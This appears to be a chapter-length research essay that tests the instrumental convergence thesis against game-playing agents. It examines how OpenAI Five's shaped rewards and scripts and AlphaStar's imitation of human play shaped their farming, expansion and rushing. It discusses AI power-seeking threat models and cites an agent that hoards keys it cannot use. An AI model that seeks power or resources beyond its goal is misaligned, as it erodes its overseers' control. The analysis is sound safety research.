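| Some gathering: every winning policy gathers some resources | An agent that regularly beats competent opponents without gathering any | No, if the agent gathered minerals to pay for the rush |
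| Investment when it pays: the agent invests when this raises its chance of winning | Repeated refusals to invest in positions where investing would clearly win it more matches | No, unless investing would have given a better chance |
| Growth first: the agent generally puts growth before attack | A strong agent that often rushes, against varied opponents and on varied maps | Yes, if "generally" means always. If it means usually, only frequent rushes do |

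The prediction that a player who wants to win will gather some resources is hard to refute. In StarCraft II, a Zerg player who opens with the 6 pool still mines to pay for the spawning pool and the zerglings. A player could instead send every starting worker to attack without mining, and the prediction would fail if this regularly beat competent opponents. In Dota 2, even a team that fights constantly gathers resources from its kills.

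To test whether an agent invests when doing so improves its chance of winning, researchers could save a position from a match and have the agent play it out many times, forcing it to order a base in some games and soldiers in the others but letting it play the rest as usual. Reliably distinguishing a 50% chance of winning from 55% takes about 1,600 games for each choice, by the usual statistical standards. The agent itself has to play these games, because an expansion that would help a professional may lose the game for an agent that can't defend it. If the agent is mixing openings in equilibrium, all of them win equally often, so the prediction doesn't favour any of them.

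A successful rush is compatible with this prediction because the rush may have been the best way to win. The result of one match can't show whether it was, since a gamble can win or lose regardless of whether it was a good choice.

Growth first is the only one of the three that a successful rush contradicts, and it is also the furthest from the published thesis. Bostrom's definition doesn't rank gathering resources above other means to an end, and Turner and colleagues show that gaining power can be the wrong move. Evidence against growth first therefore wouldn't refute the thesis. Nor would evidence for it establish the thesis, because an agent might expand only because it copied humans or because its training opponents rarely attacked early.

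### Changing the goal

Instrumental convergence is a claim about agents with many different goals. If an agent trained to win expands in every match, that is evidence that expansion helps it win. If a thousand more agents with the same goal also expanded, the evidence would be stronger, but it wouldn't show that expansion helps with other goals.

This thought experiment changes an agent's goal in StarCraft II but keeps the units, prices and opponents the same. The table compares what would help the agent if it had to win with no time limit, win within five minutes, survive for ten minutes, or keep one chosen unit alive until the match ends.

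| Goal | Mining with the first workers | Second base | Rush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at any time | Useful | Useful if it survives long enough to pay back | Useful against a greedy opponent |
| Win within five minutes | Useful | Usually too slow | Usually the best chance |
| Survive for ten minutes | Useful for defence | Useful if early and well defended | Risky, unless it cripples the opponent |
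| Keep one unit alive until the match ends | Hardly needed | Hardly needed | Hardly needed |

A player that wants to win within five minutes has too little time for most investments. In the earlier calculation, a second base with 16 new workers took about 203 seconds to repay its cost. Even if the player ordered the base after one minute, it would break even at around 4:23, leaving 37 seconds to buy soldiers with the profit, cross the map and win. Individual workers repay their cost much faster, so some early growth still helps.

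An agent that has to survive for ten minutes can make more use of a second base, but only if it orders the base and its workers by about 6:37. After that, they won't earn back their cost before the ten minutes are up, so minerals are better spent on defences. An agent with the ordinary goal of winning might still reasonably expand at that point.

The agent that has to keep one unit alive might hide it in a corner of the map and let the opponent destroy everything else. The match would soon end with the unit still alive. If the goal were to keep the unit alive for as long as possible, the agent would have to prolong the match, and an economy that could build defences would become valuable. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) makes a related point about a robot that fetches coffee. The robot has a reason to survive only until it delivers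 the coffee, whereas longer-term goals give an agent longer-lasting subgoals.

Mining is thus useful for more of these goals than expansion is, and a rush is useful for fewer. But a longer list of goals could change this ranking. If every goal required a long match, expansion would look useful for almost all of them. A real experiment would have to choose its goals in advance, train separate agents from scratch on each, and compare how many workers and bases they built.

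### When an opponent's loss is as good as a gain

A raid on workers can raise a player's relative income more than growth does. Suppose each side has 16 workers on one base and earns about 941 minerals a minute in real time. If one player kills four of the other's workers without losing any, the victim's income falls to about 706, and the raider earns 33% more than the victim. If the raider instead built eight more workers on the same base, the lead would be only about 21%, because of saturation.

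The comparison leaves out the cost of the raiding soldiers, and the victim can replace the workers for 200 minerals and about 48 seconds of production. But it shows why counting an agent's own workers and bases isn't enough.

Power over the result of a match is rivalrous, because raising one player's chance of winning lowers the other's. Power isn't always rivalrous. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each give way to anyone who asked for different toppings, so each has complete power over the order. When agents want incompatible things and won't give way, Tarsney thinks power is at least partly rivalrous, but he leaves open when agents would generally try to disempower others. Turner and colleagues also have no formal account of when seeking power, in their sense, tends to disempower others.

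In StarCraft II, the rules supply the missing step, because a player can win only by beating an opponent. An agent that raids instead of expanding may therefore be seeking power while neglecting resources. Its behaviour would be evidence against the prediction that a player builds its economy first, but would fit a version of the instrumental convergence thesis that predicts power-seeking rather than resource gathering.

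### Game-playing agents as evidence for the thesis

Some authors cite games in support of convergence, but their claims are narrower than the claim that economic growth comes first. Turner and colleagues observe that avoiding virtual death in Atari games helps an agent both complete the game and satisfy curiosity, citing a 2019 study of curiosity-driven agents. This example compares two goals, as a claim about convergence requires, but the subgoal they share is survival rather than gathering resources.

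Ngo and colleagues cite experiments with text-based games in which language models tuned to maximise the game's reward took the most power-seeking actions. They mention StarCraft II separately, as a complex game in which neural networks have reached human-level performance. Turner mentions Dota 2 as an example of the growing range of tasks that reinforcement learning agents can learn. Neither passage uses AlphaStar or OpenAI Five as evidence that agents accumulate resources.

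Ngo and colleagues describe another experiment, in which an agent earned rewards for opening boxes that each required a key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so every key was valuable. When researchers tested the agent with more keys than boxes, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Thorstad, discussing the same experiment, points out that many such examples rely on very simple systems.

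The agent with the keys seems to have learned to value gathering for its own sake, or at least to gather out of habit. Ngo and colleagues suggest that training on many tasks that require resources could have the same effect on a larger scale. An agent that gathers resources only as a means should stop when they no longer help. In StarCraft II, one could test for this by setting a deadline and checking whether the agent still builds workers when it is too late for them to mine more minerals than they cost.

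## Whether either system was trained only to win

Neither system was trained only to win. OpenAI rewarded its program for gaining gold and experience and for destroying towers, as well as for winning. DeepMind rewarded AlphaStar mainly for the result of the match, but also trained it to play like the people whose games it had studied. An agent may therefore gather resources because doing so earns a reward, or because humans do it.

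### What OpenAI Five earned rewards for

Berner and colleagues wanted the policy with the best chance of beating professionals. In practice they maximised a sum of rewards for events that Dota players generally consider good. Members of the team chose these events at the start of the project, from their own knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes later. Most are figures that human players use to judge how a match is going, according to OpenAI (2018), which described an earlier version of the program. These are the main weights:

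| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | The hero who gains it |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Taking the enemy ancient from full health to zero | 5 | Every hero on the team |
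| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6, besides the gold and experience | The hero who makes the kill |
| Landing the killing blow on a creep | −0.16, besides the gold and experience | The hero who lands it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |

Kills still earn a net reward despite their negative weights. The gold and experience from a kill add so much reward that OpenAI used the negative weights to reduce the total, which is still about 0.4 for a creep.

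OpenAI then subtracted the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward, so one team's gain is always the other's loss. A winning hero gets 5 and a losing hero gets −5. The subtraction also rewards a team for holding the enemy back. If each enemy hero earns 1,000 less gold, the team's rewards rise as much as if each of its own heroes had earned 1,000 more.

Suppose that all five heroes get 1,000 gold ahead of their opponents in the opening moments of a match. Each receives 0.006 × 1,000 = 6, which is more than the reward for winning. The same lead is worth less later, because OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for the result by

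0.6^(T/10)

where T is the number of minutes since the match began. At minute 10 the lead is worth 3.6, and at minute 30 about 1.3. Heroes earn far more late in a match, and without this correction the training would have concentrated on the late game.

The correction also acts as a second discount on growth. By the end of training, OpenAI Five had a horizon of 14 minutes. Combined with the time factor, this means a hero that gives up 100 gold now has to gain about 340 gold ten minutes later to earn the same reward. Heroes farm much faster later in the game, so an investment may still return that much, but a player who cared only about winning wouldn't need it to.

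Discounting also shrinks the reward for winning. At the start of a match, a result 30 minutes away counts for about 12% of its full value, so the 10-point difference between winning and losing is worth about 1.2 points, as much as an immediate lead of 200 gold per hero. In the opening minutes, OpenAI Five's direct incentive came mostly from the shaped rewards.

### Whether the weights favoured farming or attacking

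The answer depends partly on a setting that OpenAI called team spirit, written τ. If a hero's own reward is ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

The parameter τ sets how much of their rewards the five heroes share, from none at 0 to an equal split at 1. OpenAI started τ at 0.3 because heroes learned basic skills faster when clearly rewarded for their own actions, then raised it to 1 during training.

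Suppose one hero farms 500 gold, worth 3 points, while its teammates earn nothing. At a team spirit of 0.3, the farming hero receives 2.28 points and each teammate receives 0.18. At a team spirit of 1, every hero receives 0.6. Destroying an outer tower gives every hero 2.25 points at any team spirit. To match that, a single hero would have to farm about 490 gold at the lower setting and 1,875 at the higher one. Raising team spirit therefore made towers more rewarding relative to gold farmed by a single hero.

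The reward weights could favour farming in one position and attack in another, depending on how much the heroes could otherwise have farmed. If five heroes spend a minute taking an outer tower, each would have had to farm 375 gold in that minute instead to earn the same reward. This leaves out the gold and experience they might collect during the attack and the risk that some of them die. Even a failed attack can earn some reward, because two-thirds of the reward for a building accrues as it loses health.

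Another term discouraged the heroes from gathering in one place. During training, OpenAI assigned each hero to some of the three lanes, the paths that connect the bases, and subtracted 0.15 points, equal to the reward for 25 gold, for every second the hero spent in the wrong lane. In a later comparison, the rule made little difference to how fast the agents improved, but OpenAI was still using it to direct where they played.

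Berner and colleagues also report that, while debugging, a team member set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero. The altered program won about 55% of its games against the original but earned roughly the same shaped reward. The researchers think this is why training had missed the improvement. Training only on game results would have favoured the change, though perhaps too weakly to notice among so many games.

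### What potential-based shaping guarantees

Rewards for intermediate results don't have to change which policy is best. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a method, potential-based shaping, that leaves the best policy as it was. The designer assigns every state s of the game a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the game moves from s to a new state s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

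F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a match of N steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᴺ⁻¹Fₙ₋₁ = γᴺΦ(end) − Φ(start)

The potentials in between cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer gives every finished match a potential of zero, only −Φ(start) remains. The agent can't change where the match starts, so the extra rewards add the same amount to every policy's total reward and the policies' ranking stays the same.

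If the potential is 0.006 times a team's lead in gold per hero and there is no discounting, a team that gets 1,000 gold per hero ahead receives 6 points immediately. It loses those points when the match ends, or earlier if it loses the lead. The early reward helps the agent learn which actions led to the lead, but the lead adds nothing to the final total unless it helps the team win.

The guarantee covers only the best possible policy. The extra rewards can still affect which weaker policy a program learns, so even perfectly designed shaping would leave some doubt about why a program farms.

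Berner and colleagues modelled OpenAI's reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but add that "the guarantees therein do not apply here". They don't say why, but the rules for gold are enough to explain it, because a hero keeps the reward for gold after spending or losing it, and none of that reward is deducted at the end of the match.

The time factor also prevents the rewards from cancelling out. A team that gains a lead of 1,000 gold per hero at minute 5 receives about 4.6 points. If the enemy catches up at minute 25, the team loses only 1.7 points, so it keeps about 3 points despite having lost its lead.

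Such a reward can rank a defeat above a victory. Counting only gold and the result, a team that leads by 3,000 gold per hero at minute 10 and then loses scores 5.8 points (10.8 for the gold minus 5 for the loss), while a team that wins with no gold lead scores 5. In a real match, the winners would also collect rewards for the buildings they destroyed, so a losing team should rarely score higher. But because it can happen, the best policy for OpenAI's reward may differ from the best policy for winning.

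### What OpenAI scripted

Hand-written rules still controlled several parts of OpenAI Five's play when it beat the world champions:

- **Items.** Each hero bought items in a fixed order. The script also kept a stock of consumables, such as healing items, until a certain point in the match.
- **Abilities.** Each hero improved its abilities in a fixed order.
- **Inventory.** A simple rule kept roughly the most valuable items ready for use and put the rest in reserve.
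- **Courier.** A script controlled the unit that carries purchases from the shop to the heroes.

During training, OpenAI varied the purchases by randomly removing items and inserting others that human players often buy for the same hero. The system used no other data from human games. The item and ability orders themselves came from an older, fully scripted program.

One script decided which hero should buy items that benefit the whole team, using the network's learned prediction of how the team's heroes would rank in wealth by the end of the match. Human teams usually leave these purchases to their poorest players, and OpenAI copied the convention.

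The scripts were mostly left over from early in the project, when the policy controlled only a few actions. OpenAI gradually gave it control of more. In December 2018, for example, the policy took over buyback, which lets a dead hero pay gold to return to the match immediately. Berner and colleagues believe the program could have become stronger without the remaining scripts, but it was already beating the best human teams while using them.

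Because a script made nearly all of OpenAI Five's purchases, the policy never had to learn whether to buy an item that speeds up farming or one that helps in the next fight. The script probably also made farming more valuable, because it spent the heroes' gold sensibly from the first training game.

### AlphaStar's reward and its human examples

AlphaStar's reward was much closer to what the convergence argument assumes. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the version that DeepMind presented in October 2019. That version received the win-only reward of 1, 0 or −1 without discounting, so a win after 20 minutes counted as much as one after five.

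But before it received any of these rewards, AlphaStar was trained to imitate human play in 971,000 recorded games, all by people in the top 22% of the rankings. DeepMind then refined the policies on 16,000 games that highly rated players had won. These agents, trained only by imitation, ranked above 84% of human players on average. An agent could hardly rank that high without a working economy, so AlphaStar must have learned to build one before it could learn from rewards that an economy helps it win.

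Human games also supplied targets during reinforcement learning. The researchers extracted a summary, called z, from each recorded game. It lists the first 20 units and buildings the player produced, and which units, buildings and upgrades appeared at any point in the game. In some training games, AlphaStar received a z drawn at random from the human data and earned extra rewards, called pseudo-rewards, for following it. In others, it chose its own strategy.

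One pseudo-reward depended on the edit distance between the human build order and AlphaStar's own, which is the number of changes needed to turn one list into the other. If the human built a second base and AlphaStar produced a zergling in its place, that is one change. The other pseudo-reward counted the entries that differed between the two records of what appeared during the game. Each was switched on 25% of the time.

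AlphaStar earned these pseudo-rewards for expanding only when z came from a game in which the human had expanded. If z came from a rush, it earned them for rushing. The pseudo-rewards therefore pushed AlphaStar towards the mixture of growth and attack found in human games. The researchers also used this method to create test opponents with particular strategies, including one that builds defensive cannons beside the enemy's base at the start of the match.

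A further penalty, applied throughout reinforcement learning, depended on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between AlphaStar's policy and the policy that had only imitated humans. This divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose the imitation policy would order a base with probability 80% and soldiers with probability 20% in some position. If AlphaStar's probabilities are the same, the divergence is zero. If it orders the base only 60% of the time, the divergence is about 0.1, and at 20% it is 0.83. AlphaStar could abandon a human habit, but the gain in wins had to outweigh the penalty.

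Vinyals and colleagues included all this because they didn't expect the program to find good strategies by trial and error. They give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will at first use them badly and lose more often, so it is unlikely to keep building them. An agent that can't yet defend or staff a second base would have similar difficulty learning to build one.

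### How much the human data mattered

The researchers trained agents with different amounts of human data to measure how much each kind contributed. They used a simplified set-up with one map, Protoss against Protoss, and shorter training. They rated each agent after 11,000 games against a range of test opponents, using the Elo scale, on which a higher number means a stronger player.

| Training | Elo rating |
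|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from that policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with z as well | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that never acts is rated 0 and the game's "very easy" built-in opponent is rated 418. The agent trained without human data was therefore weaker than an opponent meant for beginners. Starting from human play raised the rating greatly, but reinforcement learning without the penalty then added only 84 points. Adding the penalty raised the rating by another 380 points, which suggests that agents trained without it lost useful behavior learned from human play before they found anything better.

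The experiment's ratings measure each agent's strength, not how many workers or bases it built. The agent without human data may have rushed badly, expanded badly or done very little. It was also rated after a limited amount of training, against opponents that had learned from human games. The result is good evidence that AlphaStar needed human data to become strong under these conditions, but much weaker evidence about whether an agent trained only to win would eventually invest in its economy.

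### The earlier version of AlphaStar

The agents that beat TLO and MaNa in December 2018 had different goals, so the October reward can't explain their play. Like the later version, they started from human games, but DeepMind then gave each agent in the league its own learning objective. One agent might have to beat a particular rival, while another might have to beat many rivals and build more of a certain unit. DeepMind adjusted these objectives during training, which lasted 14 days, compared with 44 for the later version.

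An agent rewarded for building an expensive unit needs the income to pay for it, so it may expand even if a cheaper army would win just as often. DeepMind's January article doesn't specify which agents had objectives like this or how much weight they carried. It also doesn't mention z, or whether the agents discounted later rewards. When one of these agents builds extra workers, it could be trying to win, favoring a certain unit, or following the human games it started from.

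### Which investments were paid for, copied or scripted

| Behaviour | Possible source other than the goal of winning |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Five farms creeps | Paid for, through gold and experience |
| OpenAI Five turns gold into items | Scripted |
| OpenAI Five attacks towers as a group | Paid for, through the rewards for buildings |
| AlphaStar builds workers and expands as humans do | Copied, and in some training games paid for through z |
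| AlphaStar rushes as humans do | Copied, and in some training games paid for through z |
| The October AlphaStar invests more than humans do | None of these directly, since training penalised the departure |

OpenAI Five was rewarded directly for both farming and early attacks, so neither behavior is good evidence that an agent will do these things only because they help it win. A shift in the balance between the two would be more informative if the reward weights stayed the same, but OpenAI changed both team spirit and the horizon during training, and each affects the relative value of farming and attacking.

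AlphaStar first learned to invest in its economy by copying human players, who had discovered that resources are useful. Reinforcement learning could then have removed the habit if it lost games. An agent that still expands after weeks of this training was probably not greatly harmed by expanding, though the penalty for departing from human play would also have helped preserve the habit. Investment beyond the human level is stronger evidence that resources are useful, because an agent had to depart from its human examples to reach it.

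## How OpenAI Five moved from early fights to selective farming

According to Berner and colleagues, OpenAI Five put large group fights ahead of gathering resources for later when it was early in training. It could win in under 20 minutes if a fight gave it an early lead. But if its opponents avoided early fights, the AI fell well behind, couldn't recover, and often lost after more than 45 minutes. Later versions still relied on group fights but chose them more carefully, pressing when they had a large lead and farming instead of fighting when they were behind.

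This account summarizes comments from human players and does not include fight counts or gold income figures. Berner and colleagues warn that the program's style is "difficult to analyze rigorously" and that the shaped reward probably influenced it. OpenAI's earlier reports, match lengths and press accounts of single games add some detail.

### Towers before gold in the June 2018 version

In June 2018, OpenAI described an earlier version of the program that later beat OG. In its first training games, its heroes wandered aimlessly. After several hours of training, it had learned to farm and to fight over the middle lane, and after several days it moved heroes between lanes to gain an advantage. It learned to push with all five heroes only after further training, so basic farming came before the group attack.

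The professional commentator William "Blitz" Lee put OpenAI Five at about the median for Dota players in last-hitting, which means landing the killing blow on a creep to earn its gold. The program was much better at choosing what to attack. Its heroes gave up gold from farming to group together and take towers, as many professional teams do. OpenAI took this as support for its belief that the program was planning far ahead.

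That inference is weaker than it looks. Destroying a tower gives a team lasting control of part of the map, but the program also earned an immediate reward for it, so it didn't need to predict the later benefit. A team with median last-hitting skill also gives up less gold by leaving the creeps than a professional team would.

OpenAI Five also hurried its opponents out of the opening phase, when most heroes stay in one lane and farm. It ambushed heroes who had advanced too far and took towers before the other team could organise a defence. It repeatedly abandoned its own safe lane, where its heroes could farm at least risk, to take control of the enemy's safe lane. Blitz said that he had learned this tactic only after eight years of play. Both teams lose safe farming, but the fighting moves to where the enemy finds it harder to defend.

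OpenAI Five gave plenty of gold and experience early on to its support heroes, who help the others survive and win fights. Human teams usually let one or two other heroes take most of the gold, because those heroes become very strong once they own several expensive items, and the supports get what is left.

In an example with invented numbers, a team can spend 1,000 gold on either a support or its main damage dealer. Spending it on the support adds 10 points of fighting strength at both minute 12 and minute 30. Spending it on the damage dealer adds only 6 points at minute 12 but 20 at minute 30, because that hero uses the item it buys to farm faster and buy more. A team that plans to fight at minute 12 should give the gold to the support.

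This is still an investment, since the gold buys lasting strength, but it matures early. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, that the team's damage peaked sooner, so it could win fights, punish mistakes and finish games quickly. The plan resembles a timing attack in StarCraft II more than a rush, because the team keeps growing but gives up some strength at minute 30 to be stronger at minute 12.

At one stage of the project, Berner and colleagues noticed that all five heroes tended to stay in a single lane and fight anyone who came. This earned more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because nobody collected the resources in the other two lanes. Training had settled on a local optimum, a strategy that every small change makes worse even though a very different one would be better. A hero who left to farm alone would weaken the group before learning to farm well enough to make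 up for it. OpenAI responded with the penalty for heroes who stray from their assigned lanes.

### Quick wins and long losses

Berner and colleagues' table lists 24 games against human teams, with lengths rounded to the nearest minute. Readers can use it to check whether OpenAI Five's wins were quick and its losses long.

| Date | Opponents | Wins (minutes) | Losses (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | OpenAI staff and audience teams | 15, 21, 24, 32 | none |
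| 5 August 2018 | Team of commentators | 22, 25 | 36 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 17 | 39, 49 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a Chinese all-star team | none | 46, 52 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 32, 48, 49 | none |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 24, 25, 26, 28 | none |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 17, 28, 32 | none |
| April 2019 | OG | 21, 38 | none |

Until the end of August 2018, every OpenAI Five win came within 32 minutes and every loss took at least 35. The program then won all 12 of its remaining games on the list, including two against Team Lithium that lasted over 48 minutes. By October it could evidently win a long game, though the length of a game doesn't show which team was ahead for most of it. The times also need some caution because opponents cut several games short by surrendering, and three wins have the same listed length, 31:33, which may be a copying error.

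OpenAI Five's early style was at its most forceful in the August wins. GosuGamers reported that in one of the games on 5 August, the bots used their advantage from the opening phase to attack the towers with all five heroes. In a warm-up game the same day, they destroyed two lanes of barracks, the buildings that guard the base, in about 13 minutes. The loss that day is poor evidence about style because the audience had deliberately chosen bad heroes for the program. Before that game began, its network predicted a 2.9% chance of winning, according to OpenAI (2018).

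The two losses later that month, at the annual championship called The International, fit the pattern only partly. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that the program had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. In the first game, paiN Gaming started strongly instead of simply avoiding fights and waiting. OpenAI Five regained some ground in the middle of the game, but paiN then won with a series of well-planned pushes. The second game included lively team fights. Both losses suggest a weakness late in the game, which might come from too little farming or from poor decisions at that stage.

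### Pressing a lead and farming from behind

Early in training, OpenAI Five kept looking for fights even when it needed resources more. Later, it chose between fighting and farming based on the state of the game. A team with a large lead wins most fights, and each win brings gold, experience and perhaps a tower. A team that is behind tends to lose fights, so farming is often its best way to recover. As training went on, OpenAI Five also began to concentrate resources in its strongest heroes, as human teams do. The team then peaked later, because those heroes need more gold before they dominate fights.

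The final version still played differently from human teams. Its heroes moved across the map much more often than human players, who tend to keep to assigned areas. It attacked with badly wounded heroes when a cautious human would have retreated, and Berner and colleagues thought it judged these risks accurately. It also used up resources sooner, along with abilities that have long cooldowns (the wait before a hero can use an ability again), which humans often save in case a better opportunity arises.

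The reward only modestly discouraged waiting. With the final horizon of 14 minutes, a reward loses about 7% of its value if the hero collects it a minute later. The rule that shrank shaped rewards as the match went on cut another 5%. An opportunity one minute away therefore had to be about 13% better to be worth waiting for. At the one-minute horizon used at the start of training, it had to be nearly three times as good. A habit of spending quickly could have formed at that stage and survived, but spending quickly may also be good play that human players are too cautious to try.

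### The two games against OG

By April 2019 OpenAI Five had trained on about 45,000 years of play, compared with 10,000 at The International the previous August. It beat the August version in 99.9% of games, according to OpenAI (2019), but those games used the latest release of Dota 2, on which the August version had never trained.

Vazquez (2019), in *A.I.-Powered Dota 2 Team Beats World Champions, Now Taking On Challengers*, called the first game against OG back-and-forth for most of its length. About five minutes in, OG killed three of OpenAI Five's heroes in close succession, and the network's estimate of its chances fell. Around minute 18, OG killed another hero and destroyed a tower, and its players asked in the game's chat for the latest estimate (The Game Haus, *DOTA 2*, 2019). Within a minute, OpenAI Five turned a team fight around, killing three of OG's heroes in a row. It gathered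 its own heroes in the middle lane and announced a winning chance above 95%. Less than two minutes later, it had destroyed two towers and both barracks there. The game ended at 38:18.

OG's Johan "N0tail" Sundstein told reporters, "I thought we had game one for sure," according to The Register (2019). If OG was in fact ahead before minute 18, the program had learned to recover from a deficit. But its network had estimated its chance of winning at above 80% after a couple of minutes, so OG's players may have misread an even game. Even if they were ahead, a single recovery that began with a team fight is little evidence about how the program farmed from behind.

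The second game went much faster. Gwern noted that OG lost towers within about ten minutes. OpenAI Five turned a strong opening phase into a series of pushes and began taking barracks at minute 17, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*. It won at 20:51. The final program could still win about as fast as the early versions had. This wasn't necessarily a rush, in the sense of giving up economic growth to attack early, because the pushes followed a successful opening phase, when heroes do much of their farming.

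Gwern also asked whether OpenAI Five had learned to play from behind, or whether its early game had become so strong that OG couldn't prolong the games as the teams at The International had. We can't tell from the OG games. The long wins against Team Lithium are somewhat better evidence of a stronger late game, though Lithium wasn't the world champion.

Observers were most surprised by the buybacks, in which the program paid gold to bring a dead hero back immediately. Upcomer's *OpenAI Five defeat Dota 2 champions OG in showmatch* reports that it did this early in the first game to keep up the pressure in the lanes. Dot Esports credited well-timed buybacks with keeping team fights going long enough for OpenAI Five to win them. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote during the match that in test games "the bots buy back, the humans laugh, and then the humans lose", as quoted in Eloti Designs'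 *OpenAI’s Dota 2 AI steamrolls world champion e-sports team with back-to-back victories*. Irpan (2019), writing the next day, thought early buybacks might have value but questioned whether they made sense.

Player.One contrasts the program's preference for short-term gains with the long-term planning of human teams. A buyback uses gold that could have bought a lasting item, but it also restores some income, because a dead hero can't farm, and it may save a tower. Under the shaped reward, heroes kept the reward for gold they spent, so a buyback didn't directly lower their reward, and the returning hero could start earning again. This gave the program some incentive to buy back often, even if doing so did little for its chances of winning.

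When OpenAI first replaced the buyback script and let the policy control buybacks, the policy used them badly, and the agents began adapting their whole strategy to games in which both teams misused them. OpenAI then introduced the change gradually, starting with a small share of the training games.

OpenAI Five also spread its gold more evenly than OG in the first game, which complicates the claim that the program had learned to concentrate its resources. The Game Haus reported that the final gap in wealth between OpenAI Five's richest and poorest heroes was just over 7,000 gold, against more than 18,000 for OG. OpenAI Five's supports took kills whenever they could instead of leaving them for a richer teammate. Winning may explain part of the difference, because successful team fights also enrich the supports. Still, the program seems to have concentrated its gold more than its own early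 versions did and less than a top human team.

### The horizon experiment

Since a short horizon discourages farming for the late game, a longer one might have caused the change in style. To test how the horizon affected strength, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and resumed its training with different horizons, the longest of which were between 6 and 12 minutes. One copy continued at 180 seconds for comparison. They started from a skilled agent because they didn't expect a beginner to plan far ahead.

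Berner and colleagues then measured how often each new agent beat the one they had started from. Longer horizons led to more wins, up to the longest they tried, but each increase helped less than the one before. They concluded that training could connect an action to rewards that arrived 6 to 12 minutes later. Many researchers, including those at OpenAI, had expected this to require fundamentally new methods.

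The experiment measured whether agents won, but not how much they farmed. An agent with a longer horizon might win more because it farms more, but it might also pick better moments to fight or defend its towers more patiently. The horizon also changes how much the result of the match counts in training. Ten minutes before the end, the reward for winning keeps about 4% of its value with a three-minute horizon and 43% with a 12-minute one. The agents with longer horizons may therefore have won more often partly because training gave more weight to winning. To find out whether they also farmed more, OpenAI would have had to compare the agents' gold and experience minute by minute.

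### Better opponents, longer horizons or changed rules

The horizon can't explain the whole change in style. OpenAI gave the discount factor for its June 2018 version as a half-life, the delay after which a reward counts for half as much. This half-life rose from 46 seconds to five minutes during training, and five minutes corresponds to a horizon of about seven minutes. Yet that version still grouped early and took towers for a fast win instead of putting farming first.

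OpenAI Five did not need its final horizon of 14 minutes to play well. In 2019 OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with a horizon that started at three minutes and rose only to six. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. The early increases in OpenAI Five's horizon may well have made farming more worthwhile, but the later ones probably mattered less.

Changed rules account for some of the early aggression. Until August 2018, each hero had a personal courier that enemies couldn't kill. The couriers delivered a constant supply of healing items, so wounded heroes could keep attacking instead of going home to recover. OpenAI credits them with the program's "signature high-pressure playstyle". Six days before its report on The International, OpenAI switched training to the normal rules, with one courier per team that enemies can kill. This made continuous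 attack harder to sustain, and the program had months to adapt before it met OG. OpenAI didn't blame the switch for its two losses at The International. New versions of Dota 2 also changed the items and the map during training, so the effect of any single rule is hard to isolate.

The couriers explain why OpenAI Five could attack without pause, but not why it later farmed when it was behind, which stronger opponents explain more directly. Because the program trained against itself, its early opponents also liked group fights and seldom punished it for neglecting its farm. Once some copies learned to decline a bad fight and collect gold, a policy that always fought would have started losing. Retreating to farm would also have become more profitable as the program got better at last-hitting. This account fits the evidence best, but OpenAI published no experiment that tests it.

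Sharing rewards may have contributed to the concentration of gold. At the initial team spirit of 0.3, a hero lost most of the reward for any gold it left to a teammate, while at 1 it lost nothing by leaving the gold to whoever could use it best. But sharing alone was not enough to cause the concentration, because OpenAI had also raised team spirit to 1 while training the June version, which still gave its supports plenty of gold.

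Rerun could have helped separate these explanations, because it trained under the final rules, with a single courier, from the start. If its early versions also favored group fights over farming, the extra couriers weren't necessary for that style. Berner and colleagues report how strong Rerun became, but not how its style developed.

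## How AlphaStar moved from rushes to more workers

AlphaStar's agents also began with early attacks and later gave many of them up. According to DeepMind, agents early in the January 2019 league favoured "cheesy" strategies, such as very quick rushes with Photon Cannons or Dark Templars. Players call a strategy cheesy when it is risky and works best on an unprepared opponent. A Photon Cannon is a Protoss defensive building that a rushing player puts up beside the enemy's base. Dark Templars are invisible soldiers that an opponent can't target without a unit or building that detects them.

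As training went on, agents dropped these rushes for other strategies. Some strengthened their economy by putting extra workers on a base. Others sacrificed two Oracles, which are flying raiders, to disrupt the opponent's workers. An Oracle raid is still an attack, so the agents didn't simply swap fighting for growth. DeepMind describes the change in only a few sentences and doesn't report how often agents rushed, how many workers they built or when in the 14 days of training the change came.

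### How the league trained its agents

DeepMind added agents to the January league by copying an existing agent, freezing the original so that it stopped learning, and training the copy against other members. Some agents had to beat one rival, and others had to beat many. Most were rewarded only for the result of a game, as the team later explained to players, but one received a reward of 1 for a win and 2 for a win in which it had built at least one Disruptor, a Protoss artillery unit.

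An agent that has to beat one rival can succeed with a rush that only this rival handles badly, but one that has to beat many rivals needs a more reliable strategy. The mix of objectives could therefore affect how many agents rushed, whether or not rushing was a good way to win.

For the October version, DeepMind started a new league from agents that had only imitated humans, so nothing the January agents had learned carried over. Vinyals and colleagues replaced the varied objectives with three fixed roles, which differ mainly in whom an agent plays:

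| Role | Agents | Trains against | Restarts from the imitation policy |
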